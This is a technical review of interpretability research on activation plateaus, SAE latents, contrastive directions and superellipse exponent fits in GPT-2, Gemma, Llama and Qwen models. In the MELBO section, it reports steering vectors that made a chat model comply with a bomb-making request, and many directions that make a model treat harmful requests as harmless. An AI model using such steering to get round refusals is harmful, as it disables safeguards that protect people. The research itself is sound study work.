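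In the simplest version of the superposition account, features turn on and off independently, and any small set of them makes a valid activation. If SAE latents are those features, a researcher should be able to build a realistic activation by combining a few latents picked at random from the dictionary. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this on activations after the first layer of GPT-2 small.

They used the SAE to encode a real activation, which typically had about 21 active latents, and replaced each latent with another one of the same strength. They tried three recipes:

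1. Random latents: each replacement comes from anywhere in the dictionary.
2. Sparsity-matched latents: each replacement is one of the ten latents whose overall firing rate is closest to that of the original.
3. Structured latents: the replacements also preserve some of the angles between latents. The researchers first replace the strongest latent. They list the 100 live latents closest to it in firing rate, and choose the one whose cosine with it is nearest to 0.42, the average cosine between two real activations (measured from the SAE's constant vector). For every other latent, they choose a replacement whose cosine with the new strongest latent equals the cosine between the two originals.

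The SAE's decoder then turns the new list of strengths into a synthetic activation. Giglemiani and colleagues moved real activations toward 1,000 targets of each main kind and recorded where the L2 response rose most steeply, in fixed steps of 0.5 units and as a percentage of the path.

The table gives the averages and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between each distribution of steps and the one for real targets. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Some rows come from repeat runs, in which the figures for real targets differed by no more than 0.1.

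| Target | Steepest rise, fixed steps | KS distance | Steepest rise, % of path | KS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 | 51.7 | 0 |
| SAE reconstruction of a real activation | 41.5 | 0.02 | 53.3 | 0.11 |
| Structured latents | 43.5 | 0.11 | 55.7 | 0.22 |
| Structured latents, strongest one chosen by firing rate only | 50.2 | 0.31 | 54.5 | 0.17 |
| Sparsity-matched latents | 49.6 | 0.28 | 57.1 | 0.27 |
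| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 55.3 | 0.19 |
| Covariance-matched random activation | 52.5 | 0.45 | 64.9 | 0.62 |

With fixed steps, structured targets behave much like real ones, while sparsity-matched targets behave more like random activations. Giglemiani and colleagues infer that the relationships between latents matter and that a bag of latents is a poor model of an activation.

The rest of the table weakens that inference. When the researchers chose the strongest latent by firing rate alone, they kept the angles within the synthetic activation but no longer controlled its angle to the base activation. The steepest rise then moved from step 43.5 to step 50.2, about the same as for sparsity-matched targets. So most of the structured recipe's advantage comes from how the target relates to the base activation, not from how the target's latents relate to each other.

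Differences in distance explain this. The steepest rise usually comes a little past halfway to the target, so it takes fewer fixed-size steps to reach when the target is closer. Dividing the averages in one column by those in the other suggests that structured targets were about 39 units away, sparsity-matched targets 43, and targets made of random latents 46. Real targets were about 40 units away.

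The recipes hardly differ when measured as a share of the path. Giglemiani and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between structured and sparsity-matched targets shrinks, but they write that both do better than random latents. In their figures, however, random latents are slightly closer to real activations than either.

All the SAE-based targets were much closer to real ones than covariance-matched activations were. This is limited evidence in favour of SAE latents, because these targets copy the latent strengths of a real activation, which are very uneven. The strongest latent accounts for about 49% of the total and the next for about 10%. Moving toward such a target therefore concentrates the change in one direction, whereas moving toward a covariance-matched activation spreads it over many.

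### Synthetic activations without plateaus

The better evidence against the bag of latents comes from scans that start from synthetic activations. In the scans by Giglemiani and colleagues, real activations withstood larger perturbations than synthetic ones, but the results also depended on how the synthetic activations were made. Structured activations withstood no larger perturbations than covariance-matched random ones, and sparsity-matched activations withstood the smallest.

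SAE reconstructions of real activations, by contrast, did have plateaus, so passing through the SAE's decoder doesn't by itself explain why the synthetic activations lost theirs. (A reconstruction may share the original's plateau simply because it lies close to the original.) A reconstruction and a synthetic activation use the same dictionary and the same list of strengths but assign those strengths to different latents, which is enough to remove much of the plateau.

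This result counts against the idea that plateaus form around any clean set of features. One possible explanation is that SAE latents aren't the model's features, in which case a synthetic activation doesn't contain a clean set of features. Another is that features constrain each other. An activation that contains a feature for Paris but none for cities might be as unlike the later layers' usual inputs as random noise is. Chan's suggestion that training makes a model robust around the activations it encounters would also explain the result, since the model never encounters these combinations.

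The recipes may also give latents the wrong strengths, since a latent that normally fires weakly can inherit the strength of the dominant one. If features are close to binary, each with its own usual strength when on, this would leave many of them between off and on, where the theory predicts no plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues matched neither the usual strength of each latent nor which latents tend to occur together, and they report that even the structured activations did not closely reproduce the cosines found in real ones. A recipe that matched all three might produce a plateau.

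*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) later found that latents are not independent in the SAE's own encoding either. The experiment adds more and more randomly chosen latent directions to a residual stream vector, each with a random weight, and then encodes the result again. Some of the latents that were active at the start disappear from the encoding, even when all the added weights are positive. This can happen because adding one direction also changes the encoder's readings of other latents whose directions overlap with it. The list of active latents is therefore not stable under addition, but the instability could come entirely from the SAE. The experiment by Giglemiani and colleagues gives more evidence about the language model, because they measured how its later layers responded.

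### Contrastive directions

A contrastive direction is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts, so it doesn't depend on a trained dictionary. In March 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared such directions with SAE latents. They used three contrasts: English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female. For each contrast, they averaged activations over thirty prompts per class, matched so that the two classes differed only in that concept.

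They then took ten new prompts from the starting class and rotated each prompt's last-token activation toward the other class, keeping its length constant. They did this at layer 2 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 7 in Qwen3-1.7B, the earliest layers for which they had SAEs. They measured the L2 response at the second-to-last layer. For comparison, they rotated the same activations toward the ten latents most active on each prompt, and along random mixture directions made from web text.

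The contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than the others. In most cases the SAE latents were hard to tell apart from the random directions. Latents picked at random from the dictionary gave similar results, as did latents typical of the opposite class, such as Mandarin latents applied to English prompts. The published curves cover all three contrasts in Gemma, but only English to Mandarin in Llama and Qwen. In Gemma, the language result also held with straight-line steps, with KL or cosine distance as the measure, and at layer 8, where the plateaus were weaker.

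Ferreira da Silva later compared the perturbation response with the model's behaviour. Steering Qwen3 from English to Mandarin raised the share of Mandarin tokens in its output to a peak of about 80%, at a rotation of about 20°. The perturbation response peaked at about the same angle, and the output began to change at roughly the angle where the response first rose above zero.

A 20° rotation moves an activation by about 35% of its length, so this is not a small perturbation. The match suggests that the model changes language at the plateau boundary, much as Finlayson and colleagues found when they steered Llama 3.1 from an English basin into a Chinese one. But Ferreira da Silva noted that steering works better for some inputs and concepts than for others, and gave figures only for this case.

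### Do SAEs miss the model's features?

The researchers took the SAE result as evidence that SAEs do not find the features a model computes with. They also saw it as confirming the two GPT-2 studies, but it agrees with them only loosely. Lee and Heimersheim found that the latents of some SAEs had more effect than covariance-matched mixtures, and that those of all the SAEs had more effect than isotropic noise.

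The comparison also favours contrastive directions for a reason unrelated to features. The English-to-Mandarin direction is the Mandarin average minus the English average, and the base activations come from English prompts, so moving along it removes what the base shares with other English text and adds something Mandarin. Adding a latent or a random mixture doesn't remove anything specific to the base. Since removal did far more damage than doubling in Lindsey's experiment, some of the contrastive directions' advantage may come from the subtraction. Starting from Mandarin prompts and moving further in the same direction could test this, because their activations contain little English to remove.

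In their June paper, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim started from ordinary web text instead, which should remove most of this advantage for a contrast such as male to female. They tested the gender direction and a wealth direction in Gemma-2-9B. The median response was larger than for isotropic directions at every angle, and the difference was statistically significant. The effect was less reliable on individual prompts, but it held for at least 63% of the 30 prompts at every angle. Isotropic noise is the weakest baseline available, so this result isn't directly comparable with the March result, where contrastive directions clearly beat mixtures.

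The choice of latents might explain part of the SAE result. The researchers mainly used latents that were already active on the prompt, as Lindsey did when doubling latents, and strengthening an active feature may not change much. But this can't be the whole explanation, because inactive latents did no better. A random draw from a large dictionary could easily miss a sensitive minority, but the result for the Mandarin latents is harder to dismiss because they should have been relevant to the contrast.

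#### Imperfect dictionaries

An SAE can also find the right features but give them slightly wrong directions. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes how a latent for the word "short" can come to include the direction for "starts with S". The SAE then uses one active latent instead of two, and the general "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short" although it should. Rewarding sparsity causes this problem, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE doesn't fix it.

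*Feature Hedging* (2025) identifies a different problem, hedging, in which an SAE too narrow to give every feature its own latent mixes correlated features together. Making an SAE wider should reduce hedging, but it makes absorption worse.

The larger the gap in sensitivity between features and random directions, the more features a latent would have to mix to look random. In the worked example with 20,000 features, it would have to mix dozens. But if the true gap is closer to the factor of 1.4 in the toy network, far fewer would be enough.

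A more basic limitation is that an ordinary SAE is trained only on activations, with no information about what later layers do with them. In the same update as Lindsey's experiment, Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic argue that a feature both represents something about the input and acts on the output. They propose training SAEs so that, on any given token, few latents are active and few matter for the loss. In a brief trial on a one-layer transformer, the resulting latents looked about as good as ordinary ones, but the researchers did not consider this conclusive.

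#### Early layers

The March experiments perturbed activations in the early layers of each network, where plateaus are easiest to see. Latents there may mostly identify the current token, and concepts such as language may only become separate features in later layers. The check at layer 8 makes this less likely, but it covered only one contrast in one model, and Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers. Lee and Heimersheim worked halfway through GPT-2 small, and the better results for SAE latents there might be due to the depth, the model or the particular SAEs.

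#### Directions that bundle several features

A contrastive direction may combine several features. Switching from English to Mandarin changes the script, the vocabulary and the likely next tokens, and averaging over prompts keeps all the changes that the prompts share. In *Progress Update #1*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes training SAEs with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 XL and using them to rewrite steering vectors as sums of several latents. The team took the results as evidence that SAEs can find variables with a causal role in the model.

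Whether bundling makes a direction more or less sensitive depends on how the effects combine. Suppose a direction of length one contains k perpendicular features in equal shares, so each gets 1/√k of the length. If a unit step along any one feature shifts the late layer by c, and all the shifts point the same way, the bundle produces a shift of

k · c/√k = c√k.

A bundle of nine such features would have three times the effect of each one alone. If the shifts were at right angles to each other instead, the bundle would have the same effect as a single feature. If each feature had to cross its own threshold, the bundle would need a larger push than any single feature in it.

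The features of Mandarin text plausibly all push the output toward Mandarin tokens. The contrastive direction could then be far more sensitive than any one Mandarin latent, even if the SAE had found every component correctly. Summing the Mandarin latents, with weights taken from the contrastive direction, would test this. If perturbing along their sum left the plateau as early as perturbing along the contrastive direction, the SAE would have captured the relevant directions but divided them more finely.

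#### A later result in favour of SAE latents

The June paper weakens the original inference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B again, using the 33 latents most active on a sample of web text. By their new measure, which compares directions with mixtures of the same directions, the network did treat these latents preferentially (the average exponent was 2.28, where 2 means no preference). In their July post on the paper, they describe SAE latents and contrastive directions as approximations of directions that the network treats preferentially.

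The March and June results can both be right, because the researchers chose the latents differently and the June measure adjusts for how sensitive each direction is on its own. A latent can require almost as large a rotation as a random direction, yet a smaller one than a mixture of itself and another latent.

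## Searches and mixtures: testing whether single directions are privileged

Testing one direction at a time requires guessing which directions are features. Researchers have tried two ways to rely less on that guess. One is to search activation space for the directions to which the model is most sensitive, then check whether those directions mean anything. The other is to compare two candidate directions with mixtures of the two, which should have less effect if the network treats the pure directions specially.

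### Searching for sensitive directions

If a network corrects errors feature by feature, tilting a perturbation slightly away from a feature direction should weaken its effect. Heimersheim and Mendel conjectured that a perturbation along a pure feature would change GPT-2 small's output sooner than one that mixes 0.99 parts of that feature with a little of another direction. Each feature direction would then be a local maximum of sensitivity, and researchers could find features by searching for these maxima.

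The researchers had no known features, so they interpolated between one real target and two covariance-matched random targets. The three targets formed the corners of a triangle, and the plateau was shortest at the real target's corner.

This is far from enough to show a local optimum. The real corner would be the best point in the triangle even if sensitivity simply rose steadily from the random targets toward the real one. At a local optimum, sensitivity would also have to drop on the far side of that corner, which the triangle doesn't cover. Heimersheim and Mendel expected sensitivity to rise further along some directions outside the triangle, because a direction toward a real activation mixes many features, and concentrating the perturbation in fewer of them should make it more effective.

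MELBO, a method that Andrew Mack developed in 2024 with Alex Turner as mentor, searches the whole space. The name stands for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviours". A follow-up, *Deep causal transcoding* (Mack and Turner, 2024), gives the objective in its simplest form:

maximise ‖Δ(R·v)‖² over all v of length one.

Here R·v is a vector of length R that the researcher adds to the residual stream at an early layer, and Δ is the resulting change at a later layer, averaged over tokens and prompts. The search starts from a random v and improves it by gradient ascent, without the researcher specifying in advance what v should do. To find more vectors, the researcher repeats the search, constraining each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

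In early experiments, Mack trained 32 such vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, using a single prompt that asked how to make a bomb. Two made the model comply instead of refusing. Another made it answer as if the question were about Minecraft, and had the same effect on questions about taming cats and mining diamonds. Random vectors of the same length mostly just changed the wording of the reply.

The results depend heavily on R. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a small replication on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, chose R using a score based on sentence embeddings. The score peaked at R = 0.7 and dropped sharply on either side, and larger values produced nonsense. An activation plateau would explain the lower limit, because a vector too short to leave the plateau would change very little. Mack and Turner choose R on a similar basis, lengthening random vectors until the later layer's response differs from a linear prediction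 by a set amount.

### Why MELBO's success doesn't show that features are sensitive

MELBO shows that some very sensitive directions have a recognisable meaning. Because it searches only for sensitive directions, it would miss any feature that the later layers barely respond to. It can also miss important behaviours. Mack fine-tuned Qwen-1.8B to swap addition for multiplication in one special case of an arithmetic task, and the search never found a vector that triggered the swap.

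A sensitive direction also need not be a feature. The search selected all 32 vectors from the bomb prompt for their large effect on a later layer, but most of them only reworded the refusal. Mack and Turner also found evidence of more than 200 linearly independent directions in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat that make the model treat a harmful request as harmless. They suggest that a model may have many features for one human concept. But a single feature could also explain the result, because adding a different inert direction to it each time would give many linearly independent vectors with much the same effect.

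The search does not depend on thresholds either. If the layers between the early and late points were linear, the best v would be the leading singular vector of their Jacobian, the direction it stretches most. Mack and Turner note that this approach can find at most as many features as there are dimensions, and is guaranteed to find the right ones only if they are perpendicular. Second-order terms can in principle identify about d^1.5 features in d dimensions if the directions are random, but the algorithm guaranteed to do so is too slow to be practical. In their tests, methods that used higher-order terms produced vectors that worked better on new prompts.

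However, MELBO may have only a modest advantage over steering with singular vectors. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) reports that singular vectors had nearly the same effect on logits as MELBO with a fraction of the compute, though MELBO did slightly better on generated text. Much of what MELBO finds therefore seems to be visible in the linear part of the response, which would not show a threshold caused by error correction.

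### Measuring the shape of a plateau

In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published a more direct test of error correction. They asked whether a perturbation that mixes two candidate features must be larger than a perturbation along either one alone to produce the same response, as it should if each feature has its own threshold.

Their main example uses the contrastive directions for wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B. They make the two directions perpendicular to the base activation and to each other, and combine them as

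d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂.

The mixing angle φ sets how much of each direction the perturbation contains. At 0° the perturbation is purely along wealth, at 90° it is purely along gender, and at 45° its component along each direction is 0.71 of its length. For each φ, the researchers rotate the activation toward d(φ) and find the angle α at which the plateau breaks. Plotting α for many values of φ traces the edge of the plateau in the plane of the two directions.

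The mixtures affect the model's text in a sensible way. When the researchers gave Gemma the opening "The other day I met someone who" and rotated the activation by 30° toward a mixture of the poverty and female directions, the model wrote about a homeless woman who had no money. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that either direction is one of the model's own features.

To describe the shape of the edge, they model the response to a displacement v as

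R(v) = F(Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ·v|ᵖ).

The fᵢ are the privileged directions, each weight wᵢ sets how sensitive the model is to fᵢ, and F converts the total into a response. The exponent p determines how much the response depends on whether a perturbation is concentrated in one direction or spread over several.

The equation for the edge follows in four steps:

1. A rotation by α moves the activation a distance of ‖a‖ sin α along d(φ) and slightly back along a. The backward part is perpendicular to d₁ and d₂, so it drops out.
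2. If only d₁ and d₂ contribute, the sum inside F equals (‖a‖ sin α)ᵖ · (w₁ cosᵖφ + w₂ sinᵖφ). The response crosses the threshold when this sum reaches some fixed value ξ.
3. Along d₁ alone, the crossing comes at an angle α₁, which gives w₁‖a‖ᵖ = ξ/sinᵖα₁. The same holds for d₂ with its own angle α₂.
4. Substituting these values into the sum removes ξ, the weights and the length of the activation.

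The result is

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

If we call the two terms in brackets x and y, the equation becomes xᵖ + yᵖ = 1, a curve called a superellipse. It is a circle when p = 2. As p grows, it bulges outward and approaches a square as p goes to infinity. In that limit, the perturbation has no effect until it crosses the threshold of one direction or the other. The researchers choose the p that minimizes the squared error over the measured points, typically 33 of them. For wealth and gender, the best fit is 2.40.

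The exponent is easier to interpret as a distance. For an equal mixture, x and y are both 2^(−1/p). If the two pure directions have the same threshold, the mixture must therefore travel

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times as far as either of them, with distance measured by sin α. This factor is 1 at p = 2, about 1.05 at p = 2.3, and 1.41 at infinite p.

### Why an exponent of 2 isn't enough

When p = 2, the sum inside F is a quadratic form:

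Σᵢ wᵢ (fᵢ·v)² = vᵀAv, with A = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ.

A is a symmetric d × d matrix even if the sum runs over 20,000 features. It has only d perpendicular eigenvectors, which determine the response together with their eigenvalues. So the features' sensitivities can't all vary independently when there are many more features than dimensions.

A quadratic response is even more limited if "privileged" means more sensitive than every nearby mixture. Take an eigenvector u with eigenvalue μ, and suppose another eigenvector u′ has a larger eigenvalue μ′. Tilting u toward u′ by an angle t changes the value of the quadratic form to

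μ cos²t + μ′ sin²t,

which is larger than μ for every small tilt. So u is less sensitive than its own mixtures with u′. A direction that isn't an eigenvector can't be an optimum either, because some small tilt will always increase its sensitivity. Only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, together with its opposite, can be more sensitive than everything around it. If several eigenvectors tie for the largest eigenvalue, all their mixtures tie with them.

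Features don't stand out on average either, if they cover the space evenly. For m evenly spread features of length one, Σᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ equals m/d times the identity matrix. Their average sensitivity is then

(1/m) Σᵢ fᵢᵀAfᵢ = tr(A)/d,

which is exactly the average over all directions.

A higher exponent removes these limits because it suppresses small overlaps. Suppose again that a space of 768 dimensions holds 20,000 features in random directions, all with a weight of 1. A unit step along one feature contributes 1 to the sum from that feature, and its small overlaps with the others add about 26 at p = 2, 1.5 at p = 3, and 0.1 at p = 4. A unit step in a random direction has only the small overlaps. The totals for the feature and the random direction are therefore 27 and 26 at p = 2, but 1.1 and 0.1 at p = 4.

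### The measured exponents

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted exponents to hundreds of pairs of directions in Gemma-2-9B. They built 33 contrastive directions: 14 for concepts such as tense, honesty and sentiment, 10 for natural languages, and 9 for programming languages. They kept the 318 of 528 possible pairs with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, because making two strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would distort them. They also tested MELBO vectors and the SAE latents most active on web text.

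The three controls were isotropic random directions, averages of 30 random differences between activations, and principal components, which are the perpendicular axes along which activations vary most. The last column of the table gives the extra distance an equal mixture must travel, calculated from each mean exponent.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra distance for a mixture |
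|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Averaged random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |

All three kinds of candidate feature have mean exponents above 2, while the controls stay close to 2. The result for contrastive directions also held in the other five models tested, but the SAE result comes only from Gemma. The contrastive result held when the perturbed layer, measurement layer, token position, response threshold or text source changed. It also held when straight steps replaced rotations and when KL or cosine distance replaced L2. Across all these variations, the mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

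Two of the controls would give values near 2 in almost any network, which makes them less informative than they look. A mixture of two isotropic random directions is another isotropic random direction, so on average it can't be less sensitive than its parts. Similarly, mixing two averages of 30 random differences gives something very close to an average of 60. These controls show that the fitting method has little bias, but not whether the network privileges some other kind of direction.

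Principal components are a better control because a mixture of two of them is not a principal component. Their exponent was not well above 2, though it could have been. Unaveraged differences between two activations would be another useful control. They involve fewer features than averaged differences but don't isolate a concept. If their exponents were also near 2.3, a high exponent would not be specific to directions with a clear meaning.

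We might expect MELBO vectors to have high exponents because the search selects directions that have more effect than their neighbours, and such directions should also tend to have more effect than their mixtures. In a network with a purely quadratic response, the same search would return eigenvectors, and their exponent would be 2. A value above 2 for MELBO is therefore evidence that the response isn't quadratic, but not that the vectors are features. The evidence is weak, since the bottom of the interval, 2.01, corresponds to an extra distance of only 0.2%.

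### Tilting the directions and testing known features

If the exponent reflects something special about the contrastive directions, it should fall as those directions tilt toward random ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tilted the directions from 40 contrastive pairs by increasing amounts, each toward a random perpendicular direction, and refitted the exponent. They repeated this with four sets of random targets. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

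Fully tilted directions are random, so their exponents were bound to match those of random directions. The steady fall in exponent as the tilt increases shows that contrastive directions have higher exponents than typical directions near them. Some nearby directions could still have higher exponents, since a random tilt in thousands of dimensions is unlikely to find them.

To test mixtures of known features, the researchers used their simplified denoising network with random weights. In the version with 8,192 features, an equal mixture of two inactive features crossed the threshold at a perturbation size of 4.70, about 12% above the size needed along either feature alone. For an example pair in the same network, the fitted exponent was 2.91, which predicts an 11% increase.

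The exponent for true features ranged from 3 to 3.4 across networks with four, eight and sixteen times as many features as neurons, and it was highest in the network with the most features per neuron. When the researchers tilted the directions until their cosine with the true features was about 0.8, the exponent dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6. They conclude that the 2.3 found in language models is probably a lower bound, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features.

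This shows that the method can detect privileged features and that misaligned directions lower the exponent. But the same low exponent could also come from well-aligned directions in a network that only weakly privileges features, and nobody knows the cosine between a contrastive direction and a real feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also do not rely much on the toy network's exact values, partly because it uses tanh³ neurons.

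Networks with learned weights would make a better calibration. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a dispute over networks with 50 neurons that have to compute 100 functions. According to one side, networks trained with an ordinary squared-error loss mostly use a shortcut instead of computing in superposition. In separate work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim showed that training with a loss based on the fourth power of the error produces a network that does compute in superposition. Measuring the exponent in both kinds of network would show whether the exponent differs between them.

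### How much can a 5% effect show?

The difference between an exponent of 2 and one of 2.3 is small in practice. If two pure directions each leave the plateau at 30°, an equal mixture leaves it at 30° with an exponent of 2 and at 31.5° with an exponent of 2.3. If the thresholds were completely independent, the mixture would leave at 45°.

The penalty grows as a mixture includes more directions. An equal mixture of k perpendicular directions must be k^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure one. At p = 2.3, a mixture of 100 directions would have to be 35% larger, compared with ten times as large if the thresholds were independent. The correction layer that Hänni and colleagues designed rounds small errors away completely, so the measured exponent indicates a much weaker preference than their theory allows. This is evidence that the network treats some directions specially, but not that it can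 remove interference from thousands of features.

Because the effect is so small, the quality of the fit matters. The median fitting error is below 2% in every setting, which the researchers describe as good, but if the true edge were a superellipse with p = 2.3, a circle would miss it by only about 2.5% on average. The fit for wealth and gender is more convincing, with an error of 1.2% where a circle would miss by about 3%. Reporting the error with p fixed at 2 alongside the error of the best fit would show how much the extra parameter helps. As it stands, the evidence is mainly that the result is consistent across many pairs and settings.

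#### A bulge without thresholds

A quadratic response can also produce a bulge, if the two directions have partly opposite effects. Suppose the later layers are linear, and let ρ be the cosine between the shifts that the two directions cause in the late layer. The edge of the plateau is then

x² + y² + 2ρxy = 1

and an equal mixture must travel 1/√(1 + ρ) times as far as a pure direction. A cosine of −0.1 adds 5.4% to the distance, which the superellipse fit would report as an exponent of about 2.36. A cosine of +0.1 would give about 1.76.

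If positive and negative cosines are equally common, the median exponent stays at 2, but the mean rises slightly above it because exponents can rise further above 2 than they can fall below it. The mean is a little above the median in all three controls, so the medians are safer to compare. The medians for candidate features, 2.16 to 2.30, are harder to explain this way, because the effects of the two directions would have to oppose each other more often than not.

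Reversing one of the two directions could rule this explanation out. The published fits cover mixing angles from 0° to 90°, so they add the directions but never subtract one from the other. Subtracting changes the sign of ρ, which would turn a bulge caused by cancellation into a dent. If the pure directions are privileged, the bulge should remain.

#### Why the true exponent could be higher

The superellipse equation assumes that only the two chosen directions contribute to the response. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim justify this by noting that features in superposition are nearly perpendicular, so overlaps with other features are small. But there are very many other features, and at low exponents their small contributions add up.

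In the worked example with 20,000 features, suppose the true exponent is 3. Along a pure feature, the sum is 1 + 1.5. Along an equal mixture of two features, those two together contribute 0.71 instead of 1, while the others still add 1.5. The required distance along the mixture is then only 4.2% longer, and the measured exponent would be about 2.27. If the true exponent were 2.3, the overlaps would hide it almost completely, giving a measured value of about 2.02.

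A measured exponent of 2.3 is therefore compatible with a stronger preference for individual features, even if the candidate directions are exactly right. How much stronger depends on the number of features and how unequal their weights are, neither of which is known for a real model. In this example, where the true exponent is 3, a perturbation along a random direction must be about 19% larger than one along a single feature to have the same effect, while a perturbation along a mixture of two features must be only 4.2% larger.

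The exponent doesn't identify the mechanism that produces the plateaus either. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue only that exponents above 2 show that the network treats the candidate directions preferentially.

### Searching for high exponents

If features have high exponents, researchers might find new features by searching for directions that maximise the exponent. This would need only ordinary activations to perturb, not labelled prompts or an SAE. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim were initially excited about the idea, but in early results the search found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 appears to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient. They haven't published the experiments, so it is hard to judge how thorough the search was.

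Cancellation is one possible reason for the failure. In a linear network, two directions whose effects have a cosine of −0.3 would have an exponent of about 4, higher than that of the true features in the toy network. A search that selects for high exponents could therefore favor pairs whose effects partly cancel. The researchers don't say whether this happened.

Vaintrob, who co-wrote the superposition theory and designed the toy network, had a similar experience with another measure of error correction. *In search of natural features* (2026) scores a direction u by how much more an MLP layer amplifies it when it is active than when it is not:

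score(u) = E[uᵀJu | u·x is large] − E[uᵀJu | u·x is small]

Here x is an activation from text, J is the Jacobian of the map from the residual stream before the MLP to the residual stream after it, and E is the average over many activations. A linear layer has the same Jacobian everywhere, so it scores zero. A layer that passes strong signals and suppresses weak ones gets a positive score.

In a version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm, random directions scored about zero, directions taken from activations scored higher, and SAE latents scored higher still. Like the mixture experiments, this suggests that SAE latents are not arbitrary directions. But the latents were not even approximately local maxima of the score. Vaintrob started searches from more than 100,000 tokens at layer 6, and every search ended at one of the same four directions. These were associated with the word "the", whitespace,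 the middles of words, and abstract nouns.

Vaintrob thinks most of these directions don't behave like features in the usual sense. They may instead reflect the broad shape of the data. The search also found two directions that the layer suppresses most when they are strong. The top three principal components account for about 84% of the length of all six directions, which Vaintrob names as the most likely reason the results could turn out to be uninteresting. The number of maxima depends on the method, since an earlier, more complicated version of the score gave about 100.

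Vaintrob then roughly replicated the mixture experiment by perturbing activations in GPT-2 XL along pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring directions. The edges of the plateaus were far from circular, and some curved inward. This supports the finding that plateaus have more structure than a quadratic response allows. But the directions mostly don't behave like features, so such structure isn't a reliable sign of a feature.

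### How a latent can look random and still be privileged

SAE latents looked much like random directions in the scans from March 2026, yet their mean exponent is clearly above 2. This is possible because the fit divides each coordinate by that direction's own threshold, sin α₁ or sin α₂. Suppose two latents each leave the plateau at 40°, as a typical random direction does. They would look ordinary in a scan of single directions, but if their equal mixture leaves the plateau at 42°, their exponent is 2.28. Two latents that each left the plateau at only 20° could have the same exponent.

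A random direction could be as sensitive as a pure latent, even though it is itself a mixture, because it can overlap with directions other than those two latents, including some to which the model is much more sensitive. The March baseline came from differences between real activations, which contain features of their own. A gap of 2° would also be easy to miss in a scan because responses vary so much between prompts.

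The mixture experiment therefore tests only part of what the superposition account predicts. Heimersheim and Mendel expected features to be more sensitive than random directions, but a set of directions can have an exponent above 2 even if every one of them is less sensitive than a typical random direction. Contrastive directions leave the plateau early and have the highest exponents, so both kinds of evidence suggest they are privileged, whereas only the exponent suggests this for SAE latents. Publishing each latent's plateau-breaking angle next to its exponents would show whether a sensitive minority of latents accounts for the result.
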